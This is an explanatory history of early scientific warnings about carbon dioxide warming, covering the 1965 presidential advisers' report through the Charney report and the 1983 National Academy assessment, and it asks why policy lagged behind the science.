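# Early scientific warnings about climate change, the delay before policy, and the comparison with AI risk

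## What had scientists warned about warming before 1977?

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which warms the Earth's surface. *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by US President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, described this danger in November 1965. The first binding international limits on emissions, those of the Kyoto Protocol, took effect forty years later, in 2005. It is unclear why policy took so long. The same question now arises about warnings from AI researchers, which is another reason to study the climate case.

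How long the delay looks depends on what counts as a warning. A finding is a claim about how the world works or about what someone has measured. A warning is a public or official statement by experts that a harm is likely or possible, whether or not they ask anyone to act. A request for action names something that governments or other people should do. Requests vary greatly in size, and asking for more research is a much smaller request than asking for less coal use. Historians have argued over the difference between warnings and requests. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, object that later writers mistook expressions of concern from the late 1970s for calls to change policy.

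### How carbon dioxide warms the air

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off the heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide is nearly transparent to sunlight but strongly absorbs infrared, particularly at wavelengths from 12 to 18 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and radiates part of that energy back down. The physicist John Tyndall established the physical basis of this greenhouse effect in 1859. Water vapour, the other main greenhouse gas, complicates estimates of warming because warmer air can hold more of it. If the air takes up more vapour as it warms, the vapour causes further warming.

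Scientists measure carbon dioxide in the air in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of air. The 1965 advisers assumed a level of 300 ppm, or 0.03 percent, for 1950. In the mid-1960s, the meteorologist Syukuro Manabe used models to estimate that even this small amount made the ground at middle latitudes about 10 °C warmer than it would be with no carbon dioxide.

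Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The oceans absorb heat and can delay this warming for decades. The measure makes estimates from different periods comparable. It doesn't include when the doubling will happen, which depends on how much fuel people burn.

### From Arrhenius to Keeling

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first numerical estimate of how much carbon dioxide would warm the climate. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) gives his result for a doubling of carbon dioxide as 5 to 6 °C. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but this looks like a mistake, because a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences published that range in 1979.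 Arrhenius pointed to coal as a possible source of the extra gas but did not warn against burning it. He did not think that warming would necessarily do harm, and at the rate of burning in his day he expected a doubling to take 3,000 years.

Another Swede, Knut Ångström, challenged the finding itself. In 1900 he reported from a laboratory experiment that a small amount of carbon dioxide absorbed nearly all the infrared the gas could absorb, so adding more would change little. Its absorption bands also seemed to overlap with those of water vapour, which is far more plentiful. Arrhenius replied a year later that Ångström had treated the atmosphere as uniform. The upper layers are very dry, and extra carbon dioxide there would still hold back heat. Neither man could settle the question because hardly any data existed on the upper atmosphere, and it stayed open for half a century.

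In 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, a British engineer, compiled existing measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature. He concluded that burning coal was raising carbon dioxide levels and that temperatures had begun to rise modestly. Two years later he estimated that carbon dioxide had increased by about 30 ppm since the late nineteenth century. This roughly matched the amount that the known tonnage of fuel would have produced, which suggested to him that the slowly circulating ocean had absorbed little of the gas. His data were crude. The 1965 advisers estimated that fossil fuels had raised carbon dioxide by only 4 percent before 1940, while Callendar believed the increase was 10 percent or more. They thought 4 percent was probably too little to explain the warming he had found.

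The American physicist Gilbert Plass refuted Ångström's objection in the mid-1950s. With better spectroscopy, he separated the absorption lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour and found that they overlapped only in part. He estimated climate sensitivity at 3.6 °C. In 1956 he wrote that there was "no doubt" that industrial carbon dioxide would in time have a "profound influence on our climate", and he expected the warming to continue for at least several centuries.

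Scientists had usually assumed that the ocean, which holds nearly sixty times as much carbon dioxide as the air, would absorb most of what industry released. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, examined this assumption in 1957. They drew on Suess's work with carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. Fossil fuels are so old that they contain none, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and this dilution can be measured in tree rings. Revelle and Suess accepted that much of the excess carbon dioxide might now be in the sea. But the rest was accumulating in the air within years or decades, and they described humanity as carrying out "a large scale geophysical experiment".

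Revelle led the group that wrote on carbon dioxide for the 1965 report, and there the carbon-14 evidence became a budget:

- By 1950 people had released fossil carbon dioxide equal to about 10 percent of the amount in the air. Had all of it stayed in the air, the share of carbon-14 would have fallen by roughly 10 percent.
- Tree rings gave a fall of 1 to 2 percent. With the more probable figure of 2 percent, the fossil carbon must have mixed into a pool five times as large as the atmosphere.
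- If the atmosphere counts as one unit, and plants and soils as another, three units remain for the upper ocean.
- Seawater chemistry resists the uptake. The ocean's carbon rises by only 1 percent when the air's rises by 12.5 percent.
- If half of the emissions stay in the air, the ocean's share is therefore 0.5 × 3 ÷ 12.5, or 12 percent. Plants and soils have to take the other 38 percent.

The shares depend on the assumptions used, and the group settled on about 15 percent for the ocean. The ocean would still absorb most of the gas over hundreds or thousands of years, but too slowly to help people then alive very much.

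The assumption that half stays in the air came from Charles David Keeling, a geochemist at Scripps. In 1958 he and his colleagues began measuring carbon dioxide nearly continuously near the top of Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole, both far from local contamination. They took some fifteen thousand readings in five years, each with a relative accuracy of about 0.1 ppm. Carbon dioxide rose by 1.36 percent from 1958 through 1963, and the increase equalled almost exactly half of what fossil fuels had emitted. Scientists had previously inferred the rise from patchy old samples, and Keeling's direct measurements showed that it was far quicker than Arrhenius had supposed.

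In March 1963 the Conservation Foundation, a New York body that funded conservation research, brought together seven people, including Keeling, Plass and an aerial photographer. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the air by 3.8 °F (2.1 °C) and warned of "immense flooding" of low-lying land as glaciers melted. They called the effects "significant not to us but to the generations to follow". According to Oreskes and colleagues, the meeting was meant to take stock of the science and propose further research.

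### The 1965 report

The report by the President's Science Advisory Committee had a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide, along with others on soil contamination, sewers and pest control. Revelle's group, which included Keeling, began by estimating how much carbon dioxide the air would hold in 2000. If fuel use stayed at its 1959 level, the amount would be about 14 percent higher than in the mid-nineteenth century. If fuel use kept growing by 5 percent a year, it would be about 30 percent higher. The group adopted a figure of about 25 percent, based on a United Nations projection of energy demand.

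The group based its temperature estimates on calculations that a scientist named Möller had published in 1963. A 25 percent increase in carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 0.6 °C if the amount of water vapour in the air stayed fixed, and by 4 °C if it rose with the temperature. A doubling would have about three times the effect, which implies a climate sensitivity anywhere from 1.8 to 12 °C. The group knew this range was too wide to be a useful estimate. Möller had also probably overestimated the warming, because he left out the heat that rising air carries upward. The group concluded that it was at present "impossible to predict these effects quantitatively", but hoped to have useful computer models within two or three years.

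Temperature records were also inconclusive. The world had warmed by about 0.5 °C between 1885 and 1940 and then cooled by about 0.1 °C by 1960, although more than 40 percent of the total carbon dioxide increase from fossil fuels came in those last two decades. The group concluded that climatic "noise" from other processes had at least partly masked any effect of carbon dioxide.

In their official warning, the scientists were restrained about the harm, writing that the changes "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings". They calculated that the Antarctic ice cap would take at least several centuries to melt, which would raise the sea by 400 feet. The historian Spencer Weart told Weather Underground, a weather site, that Revelle and Keeling already understood that the buildup could bring a devastating rise in sea level.

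The group asked for precise measurements of carbon dioxide to continue for at least several decades, and for more study of how the ocean and living things remove it. They also wanted a thorough study of ways to deliberately cool the Earth. Their main example was spreading small, floating, reflective particles over large areas of ocean to reflect more sunlight back into space. They estimated that a 1 percent change in reflectivity would cost about $500 million a year, which did "not seem excessive" to them. The idea was less eccentric in 1965 than it sounds today, because the US government had been funding research on changing the weather since shortly after the Second World War.

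Revelle's group did not propose burning less fuel. The main report suggested "special taxes" on polluters in general, as Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes, but the group did not apply this idea to coal or oil. In his covering letter, Johnson asked government departments to consider the recommendations and gave the "highest priority of all" to having more and better scientists and engineers work on pollution. If the delay is dated from 1965, it began before these advisers had asked the government to limit emissions.

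Historians disagree about how far the warning spread in Washington. Oreskes and colleagues find it in agency reports, congressional hearings and the papers of President Nixon's staff. In July 1970 one of Nixon's aides, John Whitaker, called human modification of the climate a "particularly hairy" problem. Senator Edmund Muskie told the Senate that year that unchecked air pollution would "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". Nierenberg and colleagues, however, hold that carbon dioxide first entered politics in 1978, when President Carter wanted to burn more domestic coal. Oreskes and her colleagues are building a legal case about what Congress knew when it passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, so they only need to show awareness. Their evidence for it is broadly consistent with a dispute over energy policy that began later.

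In 1969, Keeling took the danger seriously but saw no immediate threat. He said that no atmospheric scientist doubted that a large enough change in carbon dioxide would change the climate, but that they held "widely divergent views concerning a possible peril". He expected that people in the twenty-first century might face a threat.

### Did scientists in the 1970s expect cooling?

Many people wrongly believe that most climate scientists in the 1970s predicted a new ice age and later changed their minds. If scientists had done so, it would partly excuse governments for ignoring the earlier warnings.

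The belief that scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling has some basis. J. Murray Mitchell, an American climatologist, showed in 1963 that the world had been cooling since the 1940s. Severe winters in Asia and North America in 1972 and 1973 brought the trend to public notice at a time of worry about food supplies. Some scientists blamed aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and dust that block sunlight. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols could be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws, and later work showed that the two had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. Geologists were also learning to explain past ice ages by slow changes in the Earth's orbit, and some forecast another ice age over thousands of years, without considering human influence. *Newsweek* ran "The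 cooling world" in 1975, and in the same year the *New York Times* printed one headline about possible major cooling and another about a warming trend.

To find out what scientists themselves were publishing from 1965 to 1979, Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR. They used terms such as "global warming" and "global cooling", and followed up references in the papers they found. Of the papers relevant to the climate over the coming decades to a century, 7 pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 to neither. Up to 1983, the cooling papers received 325 citations and the warming papers 2,043.

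The method has weaknesses. Another researcher could not fully reproduce the search, since part of it relied on following references by hand. Many papers made no forecast, and the three authors classed them by the sign of the effect they studied, so a calculation of warming from doubled carbon dioxide counted as a warming paper. The period also runs to 1979, by which time opinion had become more settled. Counting only the listed papers from 1976 or earlier gives 6 cooling, 12 neutral and 24 warming. The ratio of warming to cooling papers falls from about six to one to four to one, but there is still no consensus on cooling.

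Selective quotation has helped the story persist. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a passage from a 1972 National Science Board report stating that the present warm period should be drawing to an end. He left out the words that placed the next glacial age some 20,000 years away, and the following sentence, in which the board thought it possible, "or even likely", that human interference had already put the climate on a different path.

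In 1967, Manabe and Richard Wetherald used the kind of computer model Revelle's group had been waiting for to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 °C. By 1975 they had added that high latitudes would probably warm more than the rest. That year the geochemist Wallace Broecker, who had served in Revelle's group, asked in the title of a paper in *Science* whether the world was "on the brink of a pronounced global warming", and concluded that it was. His conclusion rested more on theory and models than on observed warming. According to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025), the idea that fossil fuels could change the global climate was "still largely theoretical" in the 1970s. The Mauna Loa series was only about two decades old, the models were primitive, and temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definite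 trend.

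## What did the assessments of 1977 to 1982 conclude?

Between 1977 and 1982, American scientists wrote four assessments of this theory for decision-makers. Three came from the National Research Council, which prepares reports for the National Academy of Sciences. The fourth came from JASON, an independent group of scientists, then mostly physicists, that advises the US government, chiefly on defence. In all four, the central estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was between about 2 and 3 °C. None of the groups asked the government to limit emissions.

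### The 1977 report

Roger Revelle, who had led the work on carbon dioxide for the 1965 report, also chaired the panel that wrote the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977). The 1977 report appeared in an Academy series on geophysics. Six federal agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, had liaison representatives for the work.

The panel began with three by-products of energy use that might disturb the climate: heat, particles and gases. It soon set aside heat and particles, which left carbon dioxide. Even ten billion people, each using several times as much energy as people did then, would release only about a thousandth as much heat as the Earth receives from the sun. Particles drop out of the lower air within weeks, and factories can filter them.

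In *Overview and Recommendations*, its opening chapter, the panel used a scenario by Harry Perry and Hans Landsberg for a late twenty-first-century world of about ten billion people, using more than five times as much energy as in the 1970s. Perry and Landsberg found that fossil fuels, mainly coal, could supply all of it. Carbon dioxide might then peak between 2150 and 2200 at four to eight times its preindustrial level. The panel estimated the warming from Manabe and Wetherald's 1975 model, which gave 2 to 3 °C at middle latitudes for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and three or four times as much near the poles. Each further doubling adds about the same amount, so four times as much carbon dioxide means 4 to 6 °C of warming, and eight times as much means 6 to 9 °C. The panel wrote of "more than 6°C", which is comparable to the difference between today's climate and that of the late dinosaurs.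 Bennett (1977), in *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup*, opened his news report with the 6 °C figure, though it described a world one or two centuries away.

The panel thought the world might have about fifty years to replace fossil fuels, but it expected both the climate research and the conversion to other energy sources to take decades. It considered the argument that governments should do nothing for now because so much was uncertain. The panel rejected this because the effects of a century of fossil fuel use would take a thousand years to dissipate, and if people waited until they felt the change, "the die will already have been cast".

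Most of the recommendations were for research. The panel wanted a worldwide programme to measure carbon in forests, soils and seawater, improve climate models and study how to protect food supplies. It also suggested that people might one day fertilise the ocean with phosphorus, so that more plankton would grow and carry carbon to the depths. It estimated that 10 million tons of phosphorus would remove about 300 million tons of carbon, roughly 6 percent of what the world's fuels released in 1975.

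One of the panel's recommendations went beyond research, calling for further study of energy conservation measures and for "their prompt implementation". The panel gave no amounts or dates, and conservation was already popular as a way to import less oil. Still, this was the closest any of the four assessments came to recommending that people burn less fuel.

### The dispute over synthetic fuel

By 1979 the choice of fuels was urgent for reasons other than climate. An oil embargo earlier in the decade had shown how much the United States depended on Middle Eastern oil, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that year had set back nuclear power. President Carter wanted more conservation, solar power and domestic oil and gas, but also more coal. In July he proposed an $88 billion plan to produce synthetic liquid fuel from coal and shale. Congress added a synthetic fuels programme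 to the bill that became the Energy Security Act of 1980.

Synthetic fuel from coal releases more carbon than the oil it replaces. In April 1979, JASON's *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979) compared the carbon that different fuels release for the same amount of heat. To produce 100 quads, somewhat less than half of what the world got from fossil fuels in 1975, natural gas releases 1.45 billion tons of carbon, oil 2.0 billion, coal 2.5 billion and synthetic fuel from coal 3 to 4 billion. Replacing oil with synthetic fuel would therefore increase emissions by 50 to 100 percent for the same heat.

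Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who chaired the JASON study, argued in the *Washington Post* in 1979 that subsidising synthetic fuel would be a mistake. In August he wrote to Philip Handler, the president of the Academy, that the government had not adequately considered carbon dioxide. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, he hoped the country would try to understand the long-term consequences before committing "very large expenditures" to the subsidy.

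George Woodwell, an ecologist at Woods Hole in Massachusetts, objected to the Energy Department's claim that carbon dioxide emissions from synthetic fuel would be insignificant. The department had estimated that one to two million barrels a day would add about 1 percent to the world's emissions in 1990. That estimate was reasonable, since the addition comes to between 0.7 and 1.8 percent using JASON's figures for carbon and assuming world emissions grew by 4.3 percent a year. But Woodwell argued that the department had very little basis for allowing "any further aggravation" of the problem, however small. Almost any single project adds little to world emissions, so the department could have used the same argument to justify nearly all of them.

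### JASON's model

JASON's work on climate began with a two-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado, in the spring of 1977. Nierenberg and colleagues write that the study had no sponsor and arose from the members' general interest, but the report's cover is marked "Prepared for: U.S. Department of Energy" and has a contract number. The members may have chosen the subject themselves and found a sponsor afterwards.

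The eleven authors were newcomers to the field and acknowledged that each of their scientific advisers knew far more about it. They chose simplified equations over a large computer model. Their simplest calculations balanced incoming sunlight against outgoing infrared radiation and left out the movement of heat around the globe. One version treated all infrared wavelengths alike and gave a warming of 2.8 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Another split the infrared into nine bands and gave 3.8 °C. A more elaborate version, the JASON Climate Model, included the flow of heat from the equator to the poles and gave an average warming of 2.4 °C, with 0.7 °C at the equator and 10 to 12 °C at the poles.

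The authors admitted that the model handled clouds poorly and ignored differences between the northern and southern hemispheres. Climate scientists outside JASON thought it too simple. MacDonald replied in part that Manabe and Wetherald's far more detailed model gave 2.9 °C. Since such different methods gave similar results, he suggested that average warming might depend mostly on how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation, and much less on the detailed motions of the air.

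MacDonald and colleagues expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2035 if fuel use kept growing by 4.3 percent a year, and between 2040 and 2060 if growth slowed. They were most worried about the poles. The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it in place. If the shelves melted, the sheet could lose a third to a half of its ice in a century. Losing all of it would raise sea level by 5 metres. MacDonald also described possible "Dust Bowl" conditions in parts of North America, Asia and Africa.

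The authors were much less certain about the overall harm. They wrote in their abstract that warming "will not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere". Nierenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that some scientists still thought warming might be good on the whole. This reading of the abstract is fair, but it fits badly with MacDonald's own chapter, where he called the extra warming at the poles perhaps the "most ominous feature" of the problem.

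### Who asked for the Charney report?

The best known of the four assessments is the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report after its chairman, Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to its foreword and preface, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested it. MacDonald and the environmental campaigner Rafe Pomerance had met Frank Press, the head of that office and Carter's science adviser, to present JASON's findings. Press then wrote to Handler on 22 May 1979.

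Nierenberg and colleagues give a different account, in which MacDonald's article in the *Washington Post* caught the attention of Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had recently warned him about carbon dioxide. Ribicoff asked Handler for scientific guidance, and because the matter seemed urgent, the chairman of the National Research Council contacted Charney directly.

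Both accounts can be true, because Handler probably received two requests, a formal one from Press and another from Ribicoff that added urgency. MacDonald was involved in both. The report itself names Press's office, and Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, covered it at the time as a "Report to president's adviser". The account of Ribicoff's part comes from an article Pomerance wrote years later. Press wrote his request before Carter announced his $88 billion plan, so the plan cannot have prompted it, although politicians had been discussing synthetic fuel since the Nixon administration.

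Charney's group of nine met at Woods Hole from 23 to 27 July 1979. All but one came from outside the Academy's Climate Research Board, which oversaw the study and wanted unbiased views. With so little time, they considered only how well scientists could predict the effect on climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. They did not consider themselves competent to forecast how much fuel people would burn, but they noted that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fuel use grew by 4 percent a year, and 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 percent. If fuel use stayed constant, carbon dioxide would not double until well into the twenty-second century.

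### How Charney's group reached 3 °C

The group first made a rough estimate from basic physics:

1. **Extra heating.** With doubled carbon dioxide, the lower atmosphere, land and oceans gain about 4 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. The group thought this figure was correct to within 25 percent, because scientists had checked the method against laboratory and satellite measurements.
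2. **Warming without feedbacks.** The Earth warms until it gives off the extra heat. The warming is ΔT = ΔQ/λ, where ΔQ is the extra heating and λ is the additional heat that each square metre gives off for every degree of warming. For a simple radiating body, λ = 4σT³, where σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. This is about 4 watts per square metre per degree, so the warming is 4 ÷ 4, or 1 °C.
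3. **Water vapour.** If relative humidity stays the same as the air warms, the added vapour lowers λ to about 2 and doubles the warming to 2 °C.
4. **Snow and ice.** As bright snow and ice melt, the surface absorbs more sunlight. This probably lowers λ by another 0.3, to 1.7, and the warming rises to 2.4 °C.

The group put the uncertainty in λ at ±0.8, which gives a warming of 1.6 to 4.5 °C. This range extends about 2 °C above 2.4 °C but only 0.8 °C below it because λ is in the denominator.

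Charney's group also found that JASON's estimate of the extra heating, 6 to 8 watts per square metre, was 1.5 to 2 times too large. MacDonald had written that climate calculations usually held water vapour constant, which leaves out the strongest feedback. If JASON's model did the same, its result of 2.4 °C was close to other estimates partly because the two errors cancelled out.

Clouds were harder to include in the models, and the group called them "one of the weakest links". Low clouds cool the Earth because they reflect sunlight, while high, thin clouds probably warm it because they trap heat. If clouds at every level increased by 1 percent, the Earth would absorb 0.9 watts per square metre less sunlight and lose 0.5 watts less heat, a net cooling of 0.4 watts. Nobody knew whether warming would bring more clouds, or at which heights.

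The group therefore used three-dimensional computer models, which simulate winds, moisture and heat across the globe, for its final estimate. It had five sets of results, three from Manabe's group at a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) laboratory in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. In the table, a "swamp" is a wet surface that cannot store heat, and a "mixed layer" is a shallow ocean that can.

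| Model run | Geography | Ocean | Seasons | Clouds respond to warming | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Simplified, one hemisphere | Swamp | No | No | About 3 °C |
| Manabe 2 | Simplified, one hemisphere | Swamp | No | Yes | About 3 °C |
| Manabe 3 | Realistic, global | Mixed layer | Yes | No | About 2 °C |
| Hansen 1 | Realistic, global | Mixed layer | Yes | Yes | 3.5 °C |
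| Hansen 2 | Realistic, global | Swamp | No | Yes | 3.9 °C |

The group judged that Hansen's runs were probably too warm and Manabe's too cool. Hansen's model carried moisture too high into the air, where it trapped more heat, and in his first run snow and ice reached too far towards the equator. Manabe's model carried too little moisture upward, and his first two runs had too little snow and ice. The group therefore took 2 °C, from Manabe's third run, as a lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs, as an upper bound.

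The group then widened the range to allow for error. It subtracted only 0.5 °C at the bottom because it had found no strong effect that would reduce the warming, and added 1 °C at the top because the effects of high clouds were so uncertain. The result was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value. The summary gave this as 3 °C with a "probable error" of 1.5 °C. Statisticians use that term for a margin with an even chance of containing the true value, but the group had not calculated any odds. It described its bounds as "at best informed guesses".

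In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. This best estimate is the same as Charney's, and the range is half as wide.

The evidence available in 1979 was thinner than this agreement suggests. Only one of the five sets of results had appeared in print, and the group knew two of the five only through personal communication. Manabe's third run had quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the group halved the warming, although all the Arctic ice had melted in summer in that run and the effect of ice might not be proportional. None of the models included ocean currents that carry heat. Their results also differed on rainfall and monsoons, and the group didn't trust their predictions for particular regions. Officials could therefore learn roughly how much the world would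 warm, but very little about what would happen to farming in any one country.

Simple physical models also supported the case for substantial warming, with results similar to those of the five runs, and no model gave negligible warming. The group looked for an effect that could cancel the warming and found none, though it acknowledged that it might have missed something.

### The ocean delay

The range from 1.5 to 4.5 °C is the warming once the climate has fully adjusted. The group also made an important finding about how long this adjustment would take. Scientists had usually assumed that heat quickly entered only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean and took around a thousand years to reach the deep water. On that assumption, the air would reach nearly all of its eventual warming within about a decade.

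Charney's group thought this left out a large body of water in between. Over more than half of the ocean, winds push surface water together and force some of it down by 10 to 20 centimetres a day, or roughly 35 to 75 metres a year. Measurements of radioactive traces in seawater supported this. Over several decades, the ocean could therefore absorb nearly ten times as much heat as its top layer alone. This would delay warming at the surface by a few decades but not prevent it.

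Cess and Goldenberg (1981) used a model to estimate how much the ocean's heat storage would delay warming. They assumed that carbon dioxide would reach twice its 1860 level by 2025. The world would then have warmed by 1.5 to 1.8 °C, compared with 3.1 °C if the ocean stored no heat. Around half of the warming would still be to come, even if carbon dioxide stopped rising that year.

The ocean delay made it risky to wait for visible evidence, because thermometers would understate the warming that past emissions had already caused. Charney's group wrote that people "may not be given a warning" until there was enough carbon dioxide in the air to make appreciable climate change inevitable. Revelle's panel had already given another reason not to wait, which was that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

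### Did the 1979 reports call for action?

Verner Suomi, the chairman of the Climate Research Board, wrote in his foreword to the National Research Council's report that its conclusions might be "comforting to scientists but disturbing to policymakers", and warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". JASON seems to have reached the opposite view a few months earlier. In a passage that Nierenberg and colleagues quote, its members wrote that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" against the effects of carbon dioxide, because the uncertainties were too great.

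The two statements are closer than they look. Suomi warned against waiting for proof in the temperature record, but he named no action for governments to take. JASON opposed drastic measures for the time being, but thought the danger serious enough to warrant a "comprehensive research effort" and policy-makers' continued attention. It discussed natural gas, nuclear and solar power, and replanting forests as ways to gain time, but did not recommend that the government adopt any of them. Neither report proposed a tax, a limit on emissions or a change to Carter's plan. MacDonald publicly opposed subsidies for synthetic fuel, but he did so under his own name.

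Nierenberg and colleagues are therefore right that neither report was a call for new policy. Their claim that expressions of concern were nothing new by then is less convincing, because Charney's group gave officials a usable range and a best estimate, which Revelle's group had not felt able to do in 1965.

The report had a mixed reception. In October 1979 the Climate Research Board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and regretted that people had taken the study for its official position. The Board objected mainly to how the Academy had organised the work, though many climate scientists also doubted that the models were good enough. That month, before examining the report, Press's office asked for a follow-up study and wanted to know how far off the problem was. The following April, Press objected angrily to a draft report on carbon dioxide by another White House body, the Council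 on Environmental Quality. He called the hazards "so speculative and uncertain" that it would be a disservice to alarm the public. In the same year Barbara Blum, the deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency, wrote an article about the administration's policy of tripling coal use by 1995. She discussed acid rain and water quality but did not mention carbon dioxide.

### The 1982 review

Some scientists thought Charney's estimate was far too high. In 1980 the physicist Sherwood Idso calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by at most 0.26 °C, less than a tenth of the Charney figure. In 1982 the National Research Council published a second assessment by a new panel under Joseph Smagorinsky, who directed the NOAA laboratory where Manabe worked. The panel reported to Academy committees, including the one preparing *Changing Climate* (1983), the larger study that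 Congress ordered in the Energy Security Act.

Smagorinsky's panel reviewed the newer models and the low estimates. It concluded that calculations like Idso's were wrong because they considered only the heat balance at the surface, which constantly exchanges heat and moisture with the air above it. The panel found no reason to revise Charney's conclusions substantially and kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Smagorinsky was not a neutral judge of Manabe's models, but his panel's objection to Idso's method did not depend on them. Like Charney's group, the panel assessed only the science and did not recommend any change in energy policy.

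## Why did the 1983 Academy report advise waiting?

Smagorinsky's review became part of the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), which also covered energy use, sea level, farming and society. The report's committee agreed with earlier panels that carbon dioxide would warm the world. It advised the US government to expand research but not to change energy policy yet, because it thought the worst effects were far off and saw few good ways to prevent them.

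### Schelling's letter

Several of the committee's members had already taken this position in 1980. Late in 1979, Senator Ribicoff told Philip Handler, the Academy's president, that Congress wanted a study of the economic and social effects of carbon dioxide as well as the physical ones. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, wrote to Handler with a similar message in January 1980. The Academy's Climate Research Board then asked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, to lead a small panel on these questions. The panel included Revelle, Smagorinsky, the physicist William Nierenberg, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Woodwell, who had objected to the synthetic fuels programme only months before.

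The panel published its findings that spring as a letter. Its members expected carbon dioxide to raise "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions" for every country, and admitted they did not know enough to address most of them. But they were not in a hurry, writing that "we believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

If the report was right, governments could safely wait, since scientists would resolve the main uncertainties before emissions had committed the world to serious harm. But scientists took 42 years to halve the range for climate sensitivity that Charney's group had published.

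### How Congress ordered the study

In June 1980, Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to promote synthetic fuels, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992. These fuels have unusually high carbon dioxide emissions. To satisfy Ribicoff and others who were worried about the gas, Congress also ordered the Academy to study how much of it synthetic and other fossil fuels would add to the air, and what the economic, physical, climatic and social effects would be. The act allowed three years for the study.

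Verner Suomi, chairman of the Climate Research Board, had asked Nierenberg in October 1979 to head a temporary panel on carbon dioxide. In September 1980 the Board created the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, made Nierenberg its chairman and nominated several members of Schelling's panel to serve on it. Nierenberg had worked on the Manhattan Project, run NATO's scientific affairs and co-written JASON's 1979 report. At Scripps he had supported Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements when money was short.

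Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues wrote the fullest account of the committee's work, using its minutes and letters in the chairman's papers at Scripps. Nierenberg is the chairman's son, as the historian Jacob Hamblin notes in *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (2011).

The committee first met in October 1980. The White House science office had provided $250,000, but the Carter administration left office without authorising the rest of the funding. After two more meetings that autumn, the committee suspended most of its work, and only Smagorinsky's panel carried on. Nierenberg and John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, lobbied the White House and Congress until the science office approved the remaining money on 26 June 1981. The full committee resumed its meetings in September, by which time it had lost almost one of its three years. Nierenberg and colleagues attribute the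 gap to the Carter administration's general indifference and the confusion of a change of president.

### What the physical scientists found

Nobody was an expert on the whole subject, so the committee gave each topic to a few specialists, who wrote chapters under their own names. Most of their findings made the danger look slower to develop or less certain than it had in earlier reports.

Woodwell thought that clearing forests released between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year. Several colleagues thought this far too high and suspected that plants and soils were absorbing carbon on balance. The disagreement affected forecasts because scientists used the share of emissions that stayed in the air to predict future levels. If fuels release 5 billion tons a year and the air gains 3 billion, that share is 60 percent. If forests release another 2 billion tons, the share falls to 3 ÷ 7,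 or 43 percent, and future emissions from fuel will add less to the air than expected. The committee compromised on a release of about 2 billion tons, the most that ocean models could accommodate. Even this was too high, because plants and soils absorbed a net 1.7 billion tons a year in the 1980s, according to figures the IPCC published in 2007.

Revelle chaired a workshop on the West Antarctic ice sheet in early 1982. He told participants that people could probably adapt if the sheet broke up over several hundred years, but that a significant rise in sea level within a century could be "a real problem". JASON had feared large losses of ice within a century, but the workshop concluded that the sheet was highly unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years and might take about a thousand. Revelle estimated that the sea would rise about 70 cm over the next hundred years, compared with 144 to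 217 cm in earlier studies. He still considered a much faster rise possible in later centuries.

The agricultural scientist Paul Waggoner expected no harm to American farming in the foreseeable future, except possibly from a shortage of water for irrigation. His forecast covered only about thirty years. At a second workshop, Revelle's group noted that climate models could not simulate extreme events or reliably forecast regional climate, the two things farmers most need to know about.

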